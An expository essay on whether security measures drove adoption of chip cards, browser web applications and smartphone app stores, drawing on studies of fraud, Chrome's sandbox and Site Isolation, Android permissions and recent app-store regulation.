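Ardizzi's *The impact of microchips on payment card fraud* follows more than 100 Italian banks through the switch to chip cards, allowing comparisons between banks and over time. Fraud fell significantly as a share of payments at cash machines and shop terminals when customers used chip cards. Banks that switched early may also have been better at preventing fraud in other ways, and a measure based on cash machine and shop payments captures little of the fraud that moved online.

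### Card users and convenience

People relied on cards long before chips arrived. Americans made 37.6 billion debit card payments in 2009, more than 100 per person, six years before the liability shift. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* puts the total for 2023 at 100.7 billion. Card use grew even though fraud on debit cards from large banks more than doubled, from $7.80 per $10,000 in 2011 to $17.63 in 2023.

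The history of chip cards is therefore good evidence about what makes firms adopt security, but weak evidence about whether security attracts users, because banks and merchants absorbed most of the losses and shoppers gained little from a safer card. Cardholders' share of debit fraud losses has since risen from under 2% in 2011 to 22% in 2023, with especially large increases for prepaid cards.

Shoppers noticed how long it took to pay. Quartz's *Online fraud is rising, thanks to those fancy chip cards* described the American switch as an ordeal, with chip cards slower at the register and awkward to use. Britain seems to have had an easier time. According to 4NI's *Chip and PIN reducing card fraud*, Paul Smith of the British Retail Consortium said most people had taken to chip and PIN "like ducks to water", though he was speaking for retailers and urging the remaining customers to start using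 their PINs.

Contactless cards removed much of the delay, because the customer only has to tap the card. It was less clear that they improved security. Fortune (2015) warned that a thief with a remote reader could pick up the card number and expiry date, which is enough for some online fraud.

Brown, Hentschel and colleagues (2022), in *The convenience of electronic payments and consumer cash demand*, tested whether the added convenience changed behavior. A retail bank replaced customers' debit cards with contactless ones as they expired. Some customers received theirs at the end of 2016, others a year later and the rest at the end of 2018, according to a post on the World Bank blog. Expiry dates were effectively random, so the groups were alike in age, income and payment habits, and any difference that appeared after a group got its new cards probably came from the cards.

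Customers with contactless cards used them significantly more often. The effect was strongest among younger people and grew as more shops accepted contactless payments. Total spending did not change, and the effect on demand for cash was too small to distinguish from zero.

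## Confining code in the web browser

Chips, PINs and bank passwords protect a payment from thieves, but they don't protect a shopper's computer from the shop's own web page. A modern page is a program that a stranger wrote, and it runs as soon as someone opens it. Browsers therefore run pages in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits what a program can reach, even if the program is hostile or an attacker takes it over. A common claim is that sandboxes made web applications such as email and maps possible.

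Popular accounts tend to merge three protections that browser makers introduced over more than twenty years.

| Protection | Introduced | What a hostile page could do without it | What it can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language sandbox and same-origin policy | 1995–96 | Read the user's files and the contents of other open pages | Run code, but read only its own site's data unless the browser has a bug |
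| Chrome's process sandbox | 2008 | Use one browser bug to install malware, record keystrokes or copy files | Use the same bug to read data from other websites, but not the user's files |
| Site Isolation | 2018, on desktop Chrome | Use a browser bug, or a flaw in the processor, to read other sites' data | Read little beyond its own site's data |

Whether sandboxes came before web applications depends on which of these protections the word refers to.

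### Letting pages run code

Early web pages held only text, pictures and links, but many site owners wanted animations and chat. In mid-1995 Sun Microsystems released the programming language Java along with a browser that could run *applets*, small Java programs embedded in web pages. Netscape soon licensed Java for version 2.0 of its browser, which also introduced JavaScript, a simpler language for controlling a page. MacManus, in *1996*, dates the finished version of the browser to March 1996.

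Applets ran without asking. Securing Java's *The Base Java Security Model*, part of a book on the language, explains that the browser downloaded and started them automatically, sometimes without the user's knowledge. Users could not be expected to judge each one, so Sun built limits into the system that ran them:

1. The programmer's software turned the applet into bytecode, which is written for an imaginary computer instead of a real processor.
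2. The browser's Java system checked the bytecode for forbidden operations, such as inventing a memory address and reading whatever was stored there. It made further checks while the applet ran.
3. When the applet asked for a file or a network connection, a component called the Security Manager allowed or refused the request.

Netscape's version gave applets no access to files and let them connect only to the server they came from. Race (2025) recalls in *So Long and Thanks for All the Applets* that an applet needed the user's permission to print.

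The *same-origin policy* protects websites from each other. Mozilla's *The Same Origin Policy* dates it to Netscape 2.0 and explains that a script can read another page only if both pages have the same protocol, host and port. A script from http://shop.example can read other pages at that address, but not pages at https://shop.example or http://mail.example. Without the rule, a script on an unfamiliar site could have copied a visitor's inbox if they were logged in to their email in another window.

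The policy has always had exceptions. Any page can display images, run scripts and embed frames from other sites. Google's developer guide *Why you need "cross-origin isolated" for powerful features* (web.dev, 2020) explains that websites already depended on these exceptions by the time people saw the value of a stricter rule.

These first defences had serious holes. In *Java Security*, Dean, Felten and Wallach (1996) showed how an applet could get around the limit on network connections. When an applet asked to connect to a machine, the browser looked up the addresses of that machine and of the applet's home server, and allowed the connection if the two lists shared an address. But an attacker who ran the directory that answered the first lookup could list two addresses for one name, that of a machine inside a company's network and that of the applet's home server. The lists then matched,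 and the applet could attack the company's machine from behind its firewall. Sun and Netscape issued patches, but another flaw the researchers had found reopened the hole.

The same paper opens by noting that applets had taken the web "by storm", so developers and users evidently adopted them before the confinement worked properly.

### Java applets, ActiveX and Flash

Microsoft's alternative, ActiveX, let a page download and run a program called a control. Most controls were ordinary machine code, like other Windows programs. Microsoft's protection, Authenticode, was a digital signature that identified the publisher and showed that nobody had altered the code. Securing Java points out that the signature could not show what the code would do. Once a user accepted a control, it had unrestricted access to the computer.

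In autumn 1996 the programmer Fred McLain demonstrated the danger with an ActiveX control called Internet Exploder, which waited ten seconds, then shut down Windows 95. McLain signed it with a genuine certificate from VeriSign, a company that issued them to software publishers. According to O'Reilly's *ActiveX and Authenticode*, a chapter from a book on web security, VeriSign revoked the certificate after several weeks of argument. Internet Explorer 3.0 could not check for revoked certificates, so this did little for its users, though Microsoft soon released a version that could. Supporters of ActiveX argued that the signing system had identified the culprit and contained the damage. Critics replied that a programmer less open about what the control did could have planted a virus.

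Honest developers could also put users at risk. Hopwood (1997), in *A Comparison between Java and ActiveX Security*, examined IntraApp, a signed control that let office workers start programs by clicking an icon on a web page. It took its list of programs from an address given in the page. An attacker could put IntraApp on another page, with a harmless-looking icon that started a hostile program. The control was "insecure despite working exactly as designed". Hopwood also mentions a control by the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, that looked for the finance program Quicken and added an entry to its queue of outgoing payments.

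Tech Monitor reported that Java became more like ActiveX in version 1.1 of its developer kit, which let applets signed by a trusted party run with the same rights as local programs. Unlike ActiveX, though, Java still had a confined mode for unknown code.

Confinement did not decide which technology people adopted. Applets were better confined than ActiveX controls, but Internet Explorer, which included ActiveX, became the dominant browser of the early 2000s. Microsoft supplied the browser with Windows, so its dominance doesn't mean people preferred ActiveX. Still, a great many people browsed the web and shopped on it with software that could give a web page's code full control of their computers.

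Both technologies eventually disappeared from the web, even though applets were confined. Microsoft left ActiveX out of Edge, the browser it launched in 2015 to replace Internet Explorer. Browser makers dropped the plug-in systems that applets depended on, and Java's developers began to retire applets in 2017. They have since disabled the Security Manager and removed the last of the applet code from the version of Java released in March 2026.

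Flash stayed popular longer than both. It was a plug-in, an add-on program that the browser ran when a page contained animation, video or a game in Adobe's format. Flash restricted what its content could do, but the player itself ran with all the user's rights, so an attacker who exploited a bug in it could gain those rights. According to Google's *Saying goodbye to Flash in Chrome*, 80% of desktop Chrome users visited a site with Flash each day in 2014, but only 17% did by July 2017.

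Security was only one of the reasons for Flash's decline. The Forrester analyst Jeffrey Hammond, quoted in eWeek's *Adobe Phasing Out Flash Player, Will End Support in 2020*, recalled that Flash was as popular as JavaScript-based tools among corporate developers in 2006. He blamed its fall on the shift to phones and on Apple's refusal to allow Flash on the iPhone. Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, had given several reasons for that refusal, including security, battery life and reliability. Adobe's *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* (2017) attributed the decision to end Flash to the progress of open web standards, which could by then do most of what plug-ins did. Adobe stopped supporting the player at the end of 2020.

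### Chrome's process sandbox

The language sandbox works only if the browser enforces it correctly, and browsers are large, complicated programs. In 2008 Chrome's *rendering engine*, which interprets and draws pages, had about a million lines of code. A page that triggered the right bug in a browser of that time could escape the language sandbox and do anything the browser could do, which was usually anything the user could do.

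Attacks of this kind were cheap. Barth, Jackson and Reis estimated in *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* that a web address with a valid certificate cost about $5, and that $50 of advertising could bring in a quarter of a million visitors. The attacker then needed only one bug that the browser's maker had not yet fixed.

Google released Chrome in September 2008 with the browser split into two parts. The rendering engine runs in a sandbox that the operating system enforces, so it has almost no access to files or other programs. A second part, the browser kernel, can use the disk and the network, and does so on the rendering engine's behalf after checking each request. Attaching a photo to an email works like this:

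1. The page asks for a file, and the rendering engine passes the request to the browser kernel.
2. The browser kernel opens the usual window for choosing a file.
3. The user picks the photo.
4. The browser kernel records the choice and lets that rendering engine upload that file and no other.

Choosing the file also grants the permission, so the user does nothing beyond an ordinary upload. In the value model, the sandbox lowers the chance of a loss and adds almost no friction. The extra identity checks at online checkouts rarely did both.

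To estimate how much the design would help, the three researchers, who all worked on Chrome, examined the 129 flaws that other companies had fixed in Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari in the year to July 2008. Of these, 54 let an attacker run any code they liked. The researchers judged that 38 of the 54 (70%) would have been in Chrome's rendering engine, where the sandbox would have limited the damage, and 11 in the browser kernel. They could not place the other five.

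The 70% is a share of known flaws, not of attacks, and companies count flaws differently. One entry in Firefox's list often covered 20 or 30 separate bugs. The figure also doesn't cover plug-ins such as Flash, which Chrome ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights. Flash relied on direct access to the computer, including its webcam and microphone, and people needed Flash to watch YouTube.

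Google made this exception because it wanted Chrome to work with existing websites. Earlier research browsers had isolated pages more strictly, but many sites did not work in them. One of these browsers, Tahoma, asked users to approve each site. Barth and his co-authors reasoned that people would not use a browser that broke their favourite sites, however safe it was. Chrome passed 99% of the 10,115 compatibility tests they ran, and they checked the 500 most popular sites by hand.

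Compatibility also kept Google from separating sites completely. A single rendering engine could hold pages from several sites, and an attacker who took it over could read the user's cookies and saved passwords for all of them. Before Chrome's release, the team found a flaw in which a page could refer to a file elsewhere and the rendering engine would request it without checking whether the page was allowed to see it. The browser kernel refused to fetch files from the user's disk this way, but it did fetch files from other websites.

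Internet Explorer 7 used an operating-system sandbox before Chrome did. Its "protected mode" on Windows Vista stopped a hijacked browser from changing the user's files, but not from reading them.

### Gmail and Google Maps

Google began testing Gmail with the public on 1 April 2004, according to the press release in ScienceBlog's *Google to launch 1G email service* (2004). Google's *Today we turn 10!* (2015) dates the launch of Google Maps to 8 February 2005. According to TechSpot's *Happy birthday! Google Maps revolutionized navigation 15 years ago*, Maps was new in letting people drag the map and see the neighbouring area without waiting for new images. About four years before Chrome's sandbox appeared, these services showed that a web page could work like an installed program.

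Chrome's sandbox was therefore not a precondition for rich web applications. Its designers wrote in 2008 that the web had "evolved to become a viable platform for applications" while most browsers kept the basic structure of Mosaic, a browser from 1993. In their account, the popularity of web applications created the need for a better sandbox.

The same-origin policy is a much stronger candidate, since it came eight years before Gmail. Without it, any site a user visited could have read their email, and few people would probably have accepted that for long. This is an inference, however, because no popular browser ever ran JavaScript without such a rule, so there are no unprotected users to compare with and there was no period when web applications stalled for lack of it.

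The same-origin policy alone was not enough to make applications like Gmail and Maps possible. They also needed faster connections and computers, and a way for a page to fetch data without reloading. Microsoft first supplied that feature in 1999, as a control for Internet Explorer 5 built with ActiveX, the least confined system of the period.

Google doesn't seem to have marketed Gmail on its security. Marissa Mayer, who helped design it, recalled in Fortune (2024) that the original pitch was "storage, search and speed". Users may have depended on the protection but taken it for granted, which could explain why the pitch left it out.

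### Spectre and Site Isolation

By the late 2010s people kept much more of their personal information in web accounts, so an attacker who could read other sites' data no longer needed the files on the computer. When researchers disclosed a processor flaw called Spectre in January 2018, Google had already spent years on *Site Isolation*, which gives each website its own rendering process.

Spectre exploits a shortcut. To save time, a processor guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but any data it loaded stays for a while in the cache, a small, fast memory. Suppose a hostile script wants to learn a secret digit stored elsewhere in the same process. In a simplified version of the attack:

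1. The script tricks the processor into reading the digit early, which the rules would normally forbid.
2. Still running ahead, the processor uses the digit to pick one item from a list of ten and loads it. If the digit is 7, it loads item 7.
3. The processor notices its mistake and discards the result, but item 7 is still in the cache.
4. The script times how long it takes to read each of the ten items. Item 7 arrives fastest, so the digit is 7.

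Repeating this lets the script read memory that the same-origin policy is supposed to protect, without exploiting a browser bug. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019), in *Site Isolation*, explain why the Chrome team decided to move the secrets out of the script's reach instead of trying to block every version of the attack. Making the browser's clocks less precise didn't work reliably, because attackers could build their own. Changing how the browser ran JavaScript slowed some programs by up to 15% and still missed some variants.

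With Site Isolation, Chrome ties each rendering process to one site. If a news page contains an advertisement from another site, a separate process draws the advertisement. The main browser process does not give a rendering process cookies or saved passwords that belong to a different site. A filter also stops pages from loading other sites' private data by requesting it as if it were an image or script. The filter lets some doubtful material through to avoid breaking working sites, and it does not protect other sites' images.

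Site Isolation took five years and about 450,000 lines of new or changed code. To measure its overhead, the team compared equal-sized groups of Chrome users on Windows, with and without it, over two weeks in October 2018.

| Measure | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering processes, median user | 4.4 | 6.2 | about +40% |
| Total browser memory, median user | 610 MB | 685 MB | +12% |
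| Time until a page first shows content, faster loads | 457 ms | 467 ms | +2% |
| The same after pressing back or forward, faster loads | 177 ms | 227 ms | +28% |

Site Isolation raised memory use by 9–13% across all users. Pages reached with the back and forward buttons slowed the most in percentage terms. They took a twentieth of a second longer on the faster loads in the table and about a third of a second longer on the slowest 1%, which already took more than four and a half seconds. Google accepted the delays and extra memory use and made Site Isolation the default on desktop computers in mid-2018. Phones still lacked it when Reis and colleagues published their results in August 2019, because they have less memory.

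In the six months before Site Isolation launched, people reported nine bugs that let one site read another's data. In the six months after, they reported two, and it limited the harm from both.

The October 2018 comparison also offers some evidence on adoption, although the team didn't design it for that purpose. The number of pages people loaded did not differ significantly between the groups, so a large improvement in security had no detectable effect on how much people browsed. Two weeks is too short to reveal a slow change in trust. Few users could have known which group they were in, but that is typical of browser security, which can affect how much people use the web only by preventing harm they would otherwise have noticed.

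### Features that waited for better isolation

Browser makers decide what web pages can do. A clear example is SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets several parts of a web program work on the same memory at once, which helps demanding programs such as the design software AutoCAD. Spectre attacks need very precise timing, and this feature can provide it. One part of the program counts upwards in the shared memory while another reads the count.

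Chrome for Developers' *SharedArrayBuffer updates in Android Chrome 88 and Desktop Chrome 92* gives Google's account of the feature's withdrawal and return. Chrome introduced SharedArrayBuffer in July 2017 and disabled it in January 2018 because of Spectre. It returned in July 2018, but only on desktop computers, where Site Isolation was running. Android phones could not support the extra processes that Site Isolation required, and they got the feature back only in January 2021. By then browser makers had agreed on another protection, under which a page can use the feature if it loads material from other sites only with those sites' consent. Firefox had adopted the same condition in July 2020.

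Google therefore took six months to restore the feature where it had isolation and three years where it did not. This is good evidence that the missing protection delayed the feature's return. But browser engineers made the decision to hold it back, and the feature mattered mainly to developers of specialized programs. Google had also first released it before any of this isolation existed, when only a few research groups knew of the danger.

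Pages that adopted the replacement protection could lose advertisements and other outside material whose owners had not given consent, so Google let desktop sites apply for extra time before the protection became compulsory. According to web.dev, the protection is required because the browser can't otherwise guarantee enough isolation "to safely enable those powerful features".

Web pages gained access to devices before Site Isolation became the default. Chrome let pages use the camera from 2012 and USB devices from 2017, after asking the user for permission. Site Isolation later made that permission safer, because a hijacked process for one site can no longer use the camera access that the user gave to another. Chrome's process sandbox was already in place when Google added these features and may have made its engineers more willing to add them, but Flash had given pages the webcam and microphone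 years earlier while running outside any sandbox.

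## App stores, app sandboxes and permissions on smartphones

When the iPhone went on sale in June 2007, outside developers could reach its owners only through web pages in the phone's browser. Apple opened its App Store a year later, and within two months people had downloaded more than 100 million apps. A popular explanation is that the store made it safe to install software from strangers. Smartphones allow a better test of this idea than browsers do, because the companies behind Symbian, the iPhone and Android checked outside software in different ways.

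### One app, from submission to a location request

Modern smartphones combine three protections. An *app sandbox* gives each program its own storage and keeps it away from other programs' data. *App review* is a check, by software, people or both, before a store lists a program. A *permission* is a specific access, such as location or contacts, that the system grants to a program. An invented weather app would meet all of them on its way to an iPhone today:

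1. The developer registers with Apple, pays a yearly fee and receives a certificate for signing code.
2. The developer adds a sentence to the app's files explaining why it needs the user's location. An app without this sentence can't ask for the location.
3. Apple scans the app for malware and forbidden functions, and a reviewer tries it out. If the app also wanted the user's contacts, the reviewer could reject it for asking for more than a forecast needs.
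4. Apple signs the approved app and lists it in the store. The phone refuses to run ordinary apps that lack a valid signature.
5. When a user installs the app, the phone creates a private folder for it. The app can draw on the screen and use the internet, but it can't open the user's messages or another app's files.
6. The user taps a button for the local forecast. The app asks the operating system for the location, and the operating system shows the user a question in a window that it controls.
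7. If the user agrees, the operating system gives the app the location. If not, the app has to ask for the name of a town.

The sandbox and permissions depend on each other. Without the sandbox, the app could skip asking for permission and look for the location in another program's files. Without permissions, the phone would have to share the location with every app or with none. Neither controls what the developer does with the location afterwards, such as selling it to advertisers. The reviewers have to prevent that, but they see only the app and not the developer's servers.

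In early 2012 a programmer discovered that the social app Path was uploading users' address books to its servers. Apple's reviewers had approved the app, and the sandbox had not stopped it because any iPhone app could then read the user's contacts. Later that year, four years after the App Store opened, Apple began requiring apps to get the user's permission to read contacts.

### Apps before the App Store

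Phones ran third-party software long before 2008. The leading system was Symbian, used by Nokia and other manufacturers. Comms Business' *The smartphone wars are hotting up* reported that 51.7 million Symbian phones shipped in 2006, and that developers were selling 6,896 apps for them, 50% more than a year earlier. By mid-2007 Symbian had 7,888 apps and 72.4% of the smartphone market, compared with 6.1% for Windows Mobile and 5.3% for BlackBerry, according to All About Symbian's *Some Smartphone Show Significant Statistics*. These figures counted only devices that could run native apps, meaning programs written for the phone's own operating system, which would have excluded the first iPhone.

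Symbian also restricted what apps could do, in response to worms that began spreading between its phones in 2004. An app that needed sensitive access had to be signed through a scheme called Symbian Signed, which involved outside testing and cost developers time and money. In October 2007 Symbian's marketing chief told eWeek (*Symbian Fosters Developer Ecosystem*) that the company had made signing faster, easier and cheaper so that developers would produce more apps. It had also given them easier access to phone functions that it once restricted. Symbian evidently thought that its security process was holding back the supply of apps.

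Small developers faced other obstacles too. Symbian's programming tools were expensive, and manufacturers built competing versions of the system, so a program for one phone might not work on another. The number of Symbian apps was growing by about half each year, but from a small base, and any of these obstacles could explain why the number stayed small.

### Why Apple made developers wait

Apple first told developers to write web applications for the iPhone, but many wrote native apps instead. Elmer-DeWitt (2007), in the Fortune article *Steve Jobs*, described weeks of "cat and mouse" between Apple and these programmers, who risked making the phones unusable. The programmers and their users wanted apps enough to do without any protection.

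In October 2007 Steve Jobs announced that Apple would release tools for writing native iPhone apps in February 2008. In the letter, preserved by the newsletter TidBITS as *Steve Jobs's iPhone SDK Letter* (2007), he attributed the wait to security. He said that opening the phone to developers and protecting its users from malware were "two diametrically opposed things", and that Apple was trying to do both. He pointed to viruses that had already spread between phones over the mobile network, and argued that the iPhone would be a highly visible target. He asked for a few months of patience in return for years of apps on "safe and reliable iPhones".

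This is the closest that smartphone history comes to a security precondition, and Apple imposed it, not users. Jobs's explanation is plausible because even the browser ran with full administrative rights on the first iPhone, so a hostile native app could have taken over the whole device. Apple had to build a sandbox before it could safely allow third-party apps.

Jobs may have had commercial motives as well. Engadget's *Jobs praises Nokia's 3rd party app scheme, but he has it wrong* (2007) predicted that Apple would sell apps through an official channel that made it money, probably iTunes. Jobs had praised Nokia for refusing to load apps on some new phones unless a signature identified the developer. Engadget pointed out that although Nokia's newer phones did require a signature, developers could usually sign simple apps themselves. Apple chose a much stricter rule, under which ordinary users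 could get native apps only from Apple.

Apple released its programming tools in March 2008 and opened the App Store on 11 July. Users downloaded 10 million apps in the first weekend, from a choice of more than 800 (Apple, *iPhone App Store Downloads Top 10 Million in First Weekend*, 2008). By 9 September they had downloaded 100 million, and the store offered more than 3,000 apps (Apple, *App Store Downloads Top 100 Million Worldwide*, 2008).

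### Cheap apps, easy payment and better phones

The App Store also solved problems unrelated to malware. Symbian users had to search for software on scattered websites, but every iPhone had an icon that opened a single catalogue. Many iPhone owners already had an iTunes account with a card on file, so they could buy an app by entering a password. Developers kept 70% of the price and left billing to Apple.

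Easy payment matters most for cheap goods, and over 90% of the apps cost less than $10. Suppose a game costs $1 and is worth $2 to the buyer, so the benefit B in the first section's value model is $1. If typing a card number into an unfamiliar website is $1.50 worth of trouble, the buyer won't buy the game, however safe it is. If the buyer can enter a password instead, and that is 10 cents' worth of trouble, the buyer gains 90 cents.

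The phone itself was also better. Fortune's *iPhone apps 1001 and counting* (2008) described BlackBerry's as the only comparable platform for software from outside developers, and noted that BlackBerry phones lacked the iPhone's touch screen and accelerometer, a sensor that detects movement. Apple's September 2008 announcement credited the iPhone's unique capabilities, its easy programming tools and the size of the audience it offered developers.

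Apple introduced the store, the payment system, the review process and the sandbox for outside apps together, so the iPhone's growth can't show which of them mattered. Google's Android makes it possible to isolate the effect of at least the review process.

### Android grew without app review

The first Android phone went on sale in late 2008. Like the iPhone, Android had a built-in store and ran each app in a sandbox, and developers kept 70% of the price. But Google did not review apps before listing them, and it allowed *sideloading*, which means installing an app from outside the official store.

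| Platform and date | Check before release | Number of apps | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbian, mid-2007 | Outside testing for apps with sensitive access | 7,888 | 72.4% of the smartphone market |
| iPhone, September 2008 | Apple reviewed every app | Over 3,000 | 100 million downloads in two months |
| iPhone, July 2011 | Apple reviewed every app | Over 425,000 | 15 billion downloads since launch |
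| Android, July 2011 | None | Over 250,000 | Over 6 billion downloads since launch |

In mid-2011 Apple's store had more apps and downloads than Google's, perhaps partly because of app review. But Google's store had less time to grow, because Android phones sold slowly until 2010. By 2012 Android had about 75% of the smartphone market. Google began automatically scanning the apps in its store that year and added human reviewers in 2015, so on the world's most popular phone system, review came after wide adoption.

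Android app downloads kept rising even though some apps harmed users. Some gathered far more personal information than they needed, and others secretly sent text messages to premium-rate numbers, earning money for the criminals behind them. By 2011 researchers had found both kinds in Google's store, and new malware was appearing at an increasing rate.

The sandbox is harder to assess, because both Apple and Google used one from the day their stores opened. The best comparison is personal computers. For decades before the App Store, people bought Windows and Mac programs that could read and change almost all of their files. Malware was common, but people kept installing software. A phone without a sandbox might have met more resistance, because phones hold more private information and can run up a bill. No large modern platform has tried it.

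### Few users read the permission lists

Android's other protection was a list of permissions that appeared before each installation. The user could accept the whole list or cancel the installation. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues tested whether people paid attention to this list and understood it.

They first surveyed 308 Android users in the United States and Canada, recruited through advertisements inside apps. Only 17.5% reported looking at the permissions when they last installed an app. The researchers also asked each person three questions from a set of eleven, each about what a particular permission allowed an app to do. Of the 302 who answered all three, eight (3%) got all of them right. A correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one right option.

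In surveys, people often exaggerate how careful they are, so the researchers also watched 25 users install a coupon app on their own phones. The participants didn't know the study was about security. Of the 24 who had installed apps before without help, four looked at the list of permissions, ten knew about it but ignored it, and ten had never noticed it. The sample is small, but the result matches the survey.

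The researchers then asked all 25 whether an app they already used could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Three of the four people whose app could do this thought it could not.

In the survey, 57% of respondents claimed to have rejected an app at least once because of its permissions. In the interviews, only five of the 25 participants could give details of such a case. Only two of the 25 had noticed the permissions, understood them and ever acted on them. Felt and colleagues suspected that people had grown tired of the warnings, because about 90% of apps triggered one. Three people volunteered that they had stopped reading the list.

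The permission list could still protect people who never read it, because a few knowledgeable users could warn the rest. Of the 25 participants, 22 looked at other users' reviews before choosing an app, and six had learned about permissions from reviews or news articles. But people had downloaded more than six billion apps while most users ignored or misunderstood the list, so it was probably not what made them willing to install apps.

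Android's designers had put the permission list before installation because they feared that frequent prompts would lead people to tap "OK" without reading. Felt and colleagues found that people already did this with the installation list, which also didn't explain why an app requested each permission. Prompts during use make the reason clear, because a request for location makes sense just after someone taps a button for the local forecast. The iPhone had asked about location this way from the start.

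Google began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was in use with Android 6.0 in late 2015, and let users refuse one permission and still use the app. Felt and colleagues had advised against offering this choice until people understood permissions better. They preferred designs in which an ordinary action grants access, as choosing a file does in Chrome.

### Sensitive permissions and demand for apps

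Even if few people read the list of permissions, those few could affect which apps succeed. Kummer and Schulte (2018), in *When Private Information Settles the Bill*, looked for this effect in data on about 300,000 apps in Google's store, most of it from April to September 2012. They classified 25 of Android's 136 permissions as privacy-sensitive, including access to contacts, location and browsing history. Google published downloads only in broad ranges, so Kummer and Schulte mainly measured demand by the number of new user ratings each month.

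Kummer and Schulte found that demand was about 6.5% lower for apps with at least one sensitive permission, after adjusting for price, category, size, developer reputation and other characteristics. Without these adjustments, apps with sensitive permissions had more ratings than others, which Kummer and Schulte explain by noting that apps with more features usually need more access.

Hidden differences in quality could still distort this estimate, so they also looked at individual apps whose permissions changed over the five months. Demand for an app was lower when it had more sensitive permissions.

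Another comparison covered 192 apps available on both Android and the iPhone. At the time, Android listed permissions before installation and the iPhone did not. Apps with sensitive permissions did relatively worse on Android, by about 13 places in a ranking of the 192. The test is well designed because it compares each app with itself, but the sample was small and consisted mostly of successful apps, and the result was only weakly significant.

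Together, the two studies give a rough idea of how strongly informed users reacted. If only 17% of users look at permissions, a 6.5% fall in demand means that more than a third of those users chose something else. Other users may have learned about the permissions from reviews, in which case a smaller share of informed users could account for the fall.

People seem to have reacted to the permissions they recognized. One sensitive permission, labelled "Read phone state and identity", let an app see the user's phone number and track the user across apps. Kummer and Schulte found higher demand for apps that requested permissions exposing the user's identity, such as this one, and suggest that people did not recognize it as intrusive. In a quiz by Felt and colleagues, only four of the 85 people shown this permission knew exactly what it allowed.

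Kummer and Schulte found no negative effect among apps with more than 75,000 installations or among those that published a privacy policy. The effect was stronger for medical and health apps. Popularity and openness therefore seem to reassure people much as well-known shops and card brands reassured online shoppers.

Users also accepted less privacy in return for lower prices. Half of the free apps used at least one sensitive permission, compared with 28% of paid apps. When developers offered free and paid versions of the same app, the free version usually requested more access. Kummer and Schulte conclude that people valued privacy too little for most developers to make a living by charging a small price for apps that respect it.

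These results are about competition between apps. A user who rejected one torch app because it requested access to contacts could install another, so a 6.5% loss for individual apps could leave the total number of installations unchanged. The results also show that an honest warning can reduce demand. In the value model, a permission list raises the perceived chance of loss, p, for apps that request a lot of access.

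### Google's identity checks for developers

Android is becoming less open. In August 2025 Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity before people could install their apps in the usual way, even from outside its own store, Google Play. To justify the change, it reported finding more than 50 times as much malware in apps sideloaded from the internet as in apps from Google Play.

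That ratio is hard to interpret because Google did not publish the numbers behind it. The gap can also be very different depending on the measure. Google's security review for 2018 found harmful apps on 0.68% of phones that had installed apps from outside its store, against 0.08% of phones that had used only the store. The first rate is about eight and a half times the second, but more than 99% of the phones with outside apps had no detected harmful app. Google also earns commission on sales in its store, so it gains when people avoid the alternatives.

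Google may still be right that sideloading exposes people who can't judge the risk. In Felt and colleagues' survey, the 28 people who usually got their apps from unofficial stores averaged 5% on the permissions quiz, compared with 22% for everyone else. The sample is tiny, but the result does not fit the idea that people who use unofficial stores are mostly experts.

The rules took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). Google chose these countries because fraudulent apps were a particular problem there, and it will extend the rules worldwide in January 2027. The rules cover Google Play, Samsung's Galaxy Store and several other phone makers' stores, according to *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). People can still install an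 app from an unverified developer, but only after several steps that include a 24-hour wait.

The one-day wait makes sense against callers who pose as the victim's bank. Some of them persuade the victim to install a "security" app that steals login codes. The trick relies on urgency, and the wait gives the victim time to hang up and ask someone. But it is also a heavy burden on everyone else, because few people who want to try an unfamiliar game will come back for it the next day.

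Verification establishes who made an app, but only review examines what the app does. Microsoft's signatures for ActiveX controls likewise identified the publisher without showing what the software did. Identity checks make it harder for a scammer to return under a new name after Google removes an app, but the scammer can use a stolen identity or pay someone else to register.

Critics object to the control the system gives Google. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, complains that developers will have to register with Google, sign its contract, pay a fee and hand over government identification. It warns that this threatens F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, many of them made by volunteers. The campaign's claim that there is "no opt-out" is overstated, because the slower route remains open. Pogorelec (2026), in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*,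 calls that route a side door for power users.

People who replace the software on their phones can also avoid the rules, which apply only to certified devices that come with Google's own services. Sharma (2026), in *There's one group of Android users Google's new sideloading rules won't affect*, explains that LineageOS, a free alternative version of Android, is not certified and that its developers have promised not to adopt the checks. Installing it takes more technical skill than most phone owners have.

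The staggered launch allows a useful comparison, because for about three months four countries will have the new rules and the rest of the world will not. If fraud losses or app installs fall in those four countries, the rules may be the cause. However, Google picked countries with severe fraud, where losses might have fallen anyway after an unusually bad period.

### Apple and the Digital Markets Act

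Apple is moving in the opposite direction in the European Union, under legal pressure. The Digital Markets Act sets special rules for large technology platforms that the European Commission designates as "gatekeepers". The Commission designated Apple in September 2023, and in January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow other app stores on iPhones in the EU.

Apple attached new charges to this freedom. Under the new terms, a developer owed Apple €0.50 for each account's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of a free app with 3 million such installations would owe €1 million a year, even if the app earned nothing. The fee did not depend on how risky an app was, so security can't justify it, though Apple argued that it paid for the technology developers used.

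The European Commission fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 for restricting how developers could direct customers to offers outside the App Store (Xinhua, *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction*, 2026). In July 2026 Apple lost a court challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper for the iPhone's operating system and the App Store (iClarified, *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules*, 2026).

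A month later Apple (2026) replaced the installation fee with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside its store. The standard commission on purchases inside the store is 26%, but most developers pay 15%. Under the new terms, which took effect on 1 October, the free app with 3 million installations owes nothing.

Apple still requires every app from outside its store to pass Notarization, a basic review that checks for serious threats and whether the app works. Apple argues that no store operator monitors an app from a website, so a criminal could harm users for a long time before anyone noticed. It also restricts who can offer apps from a website or run a store. Companies can qualify by passing a credit check, having venture funding or completing a financial audit, for example. These tests make it easier to trace whoever is responsible for an app, but many hobbyists would fail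 them.

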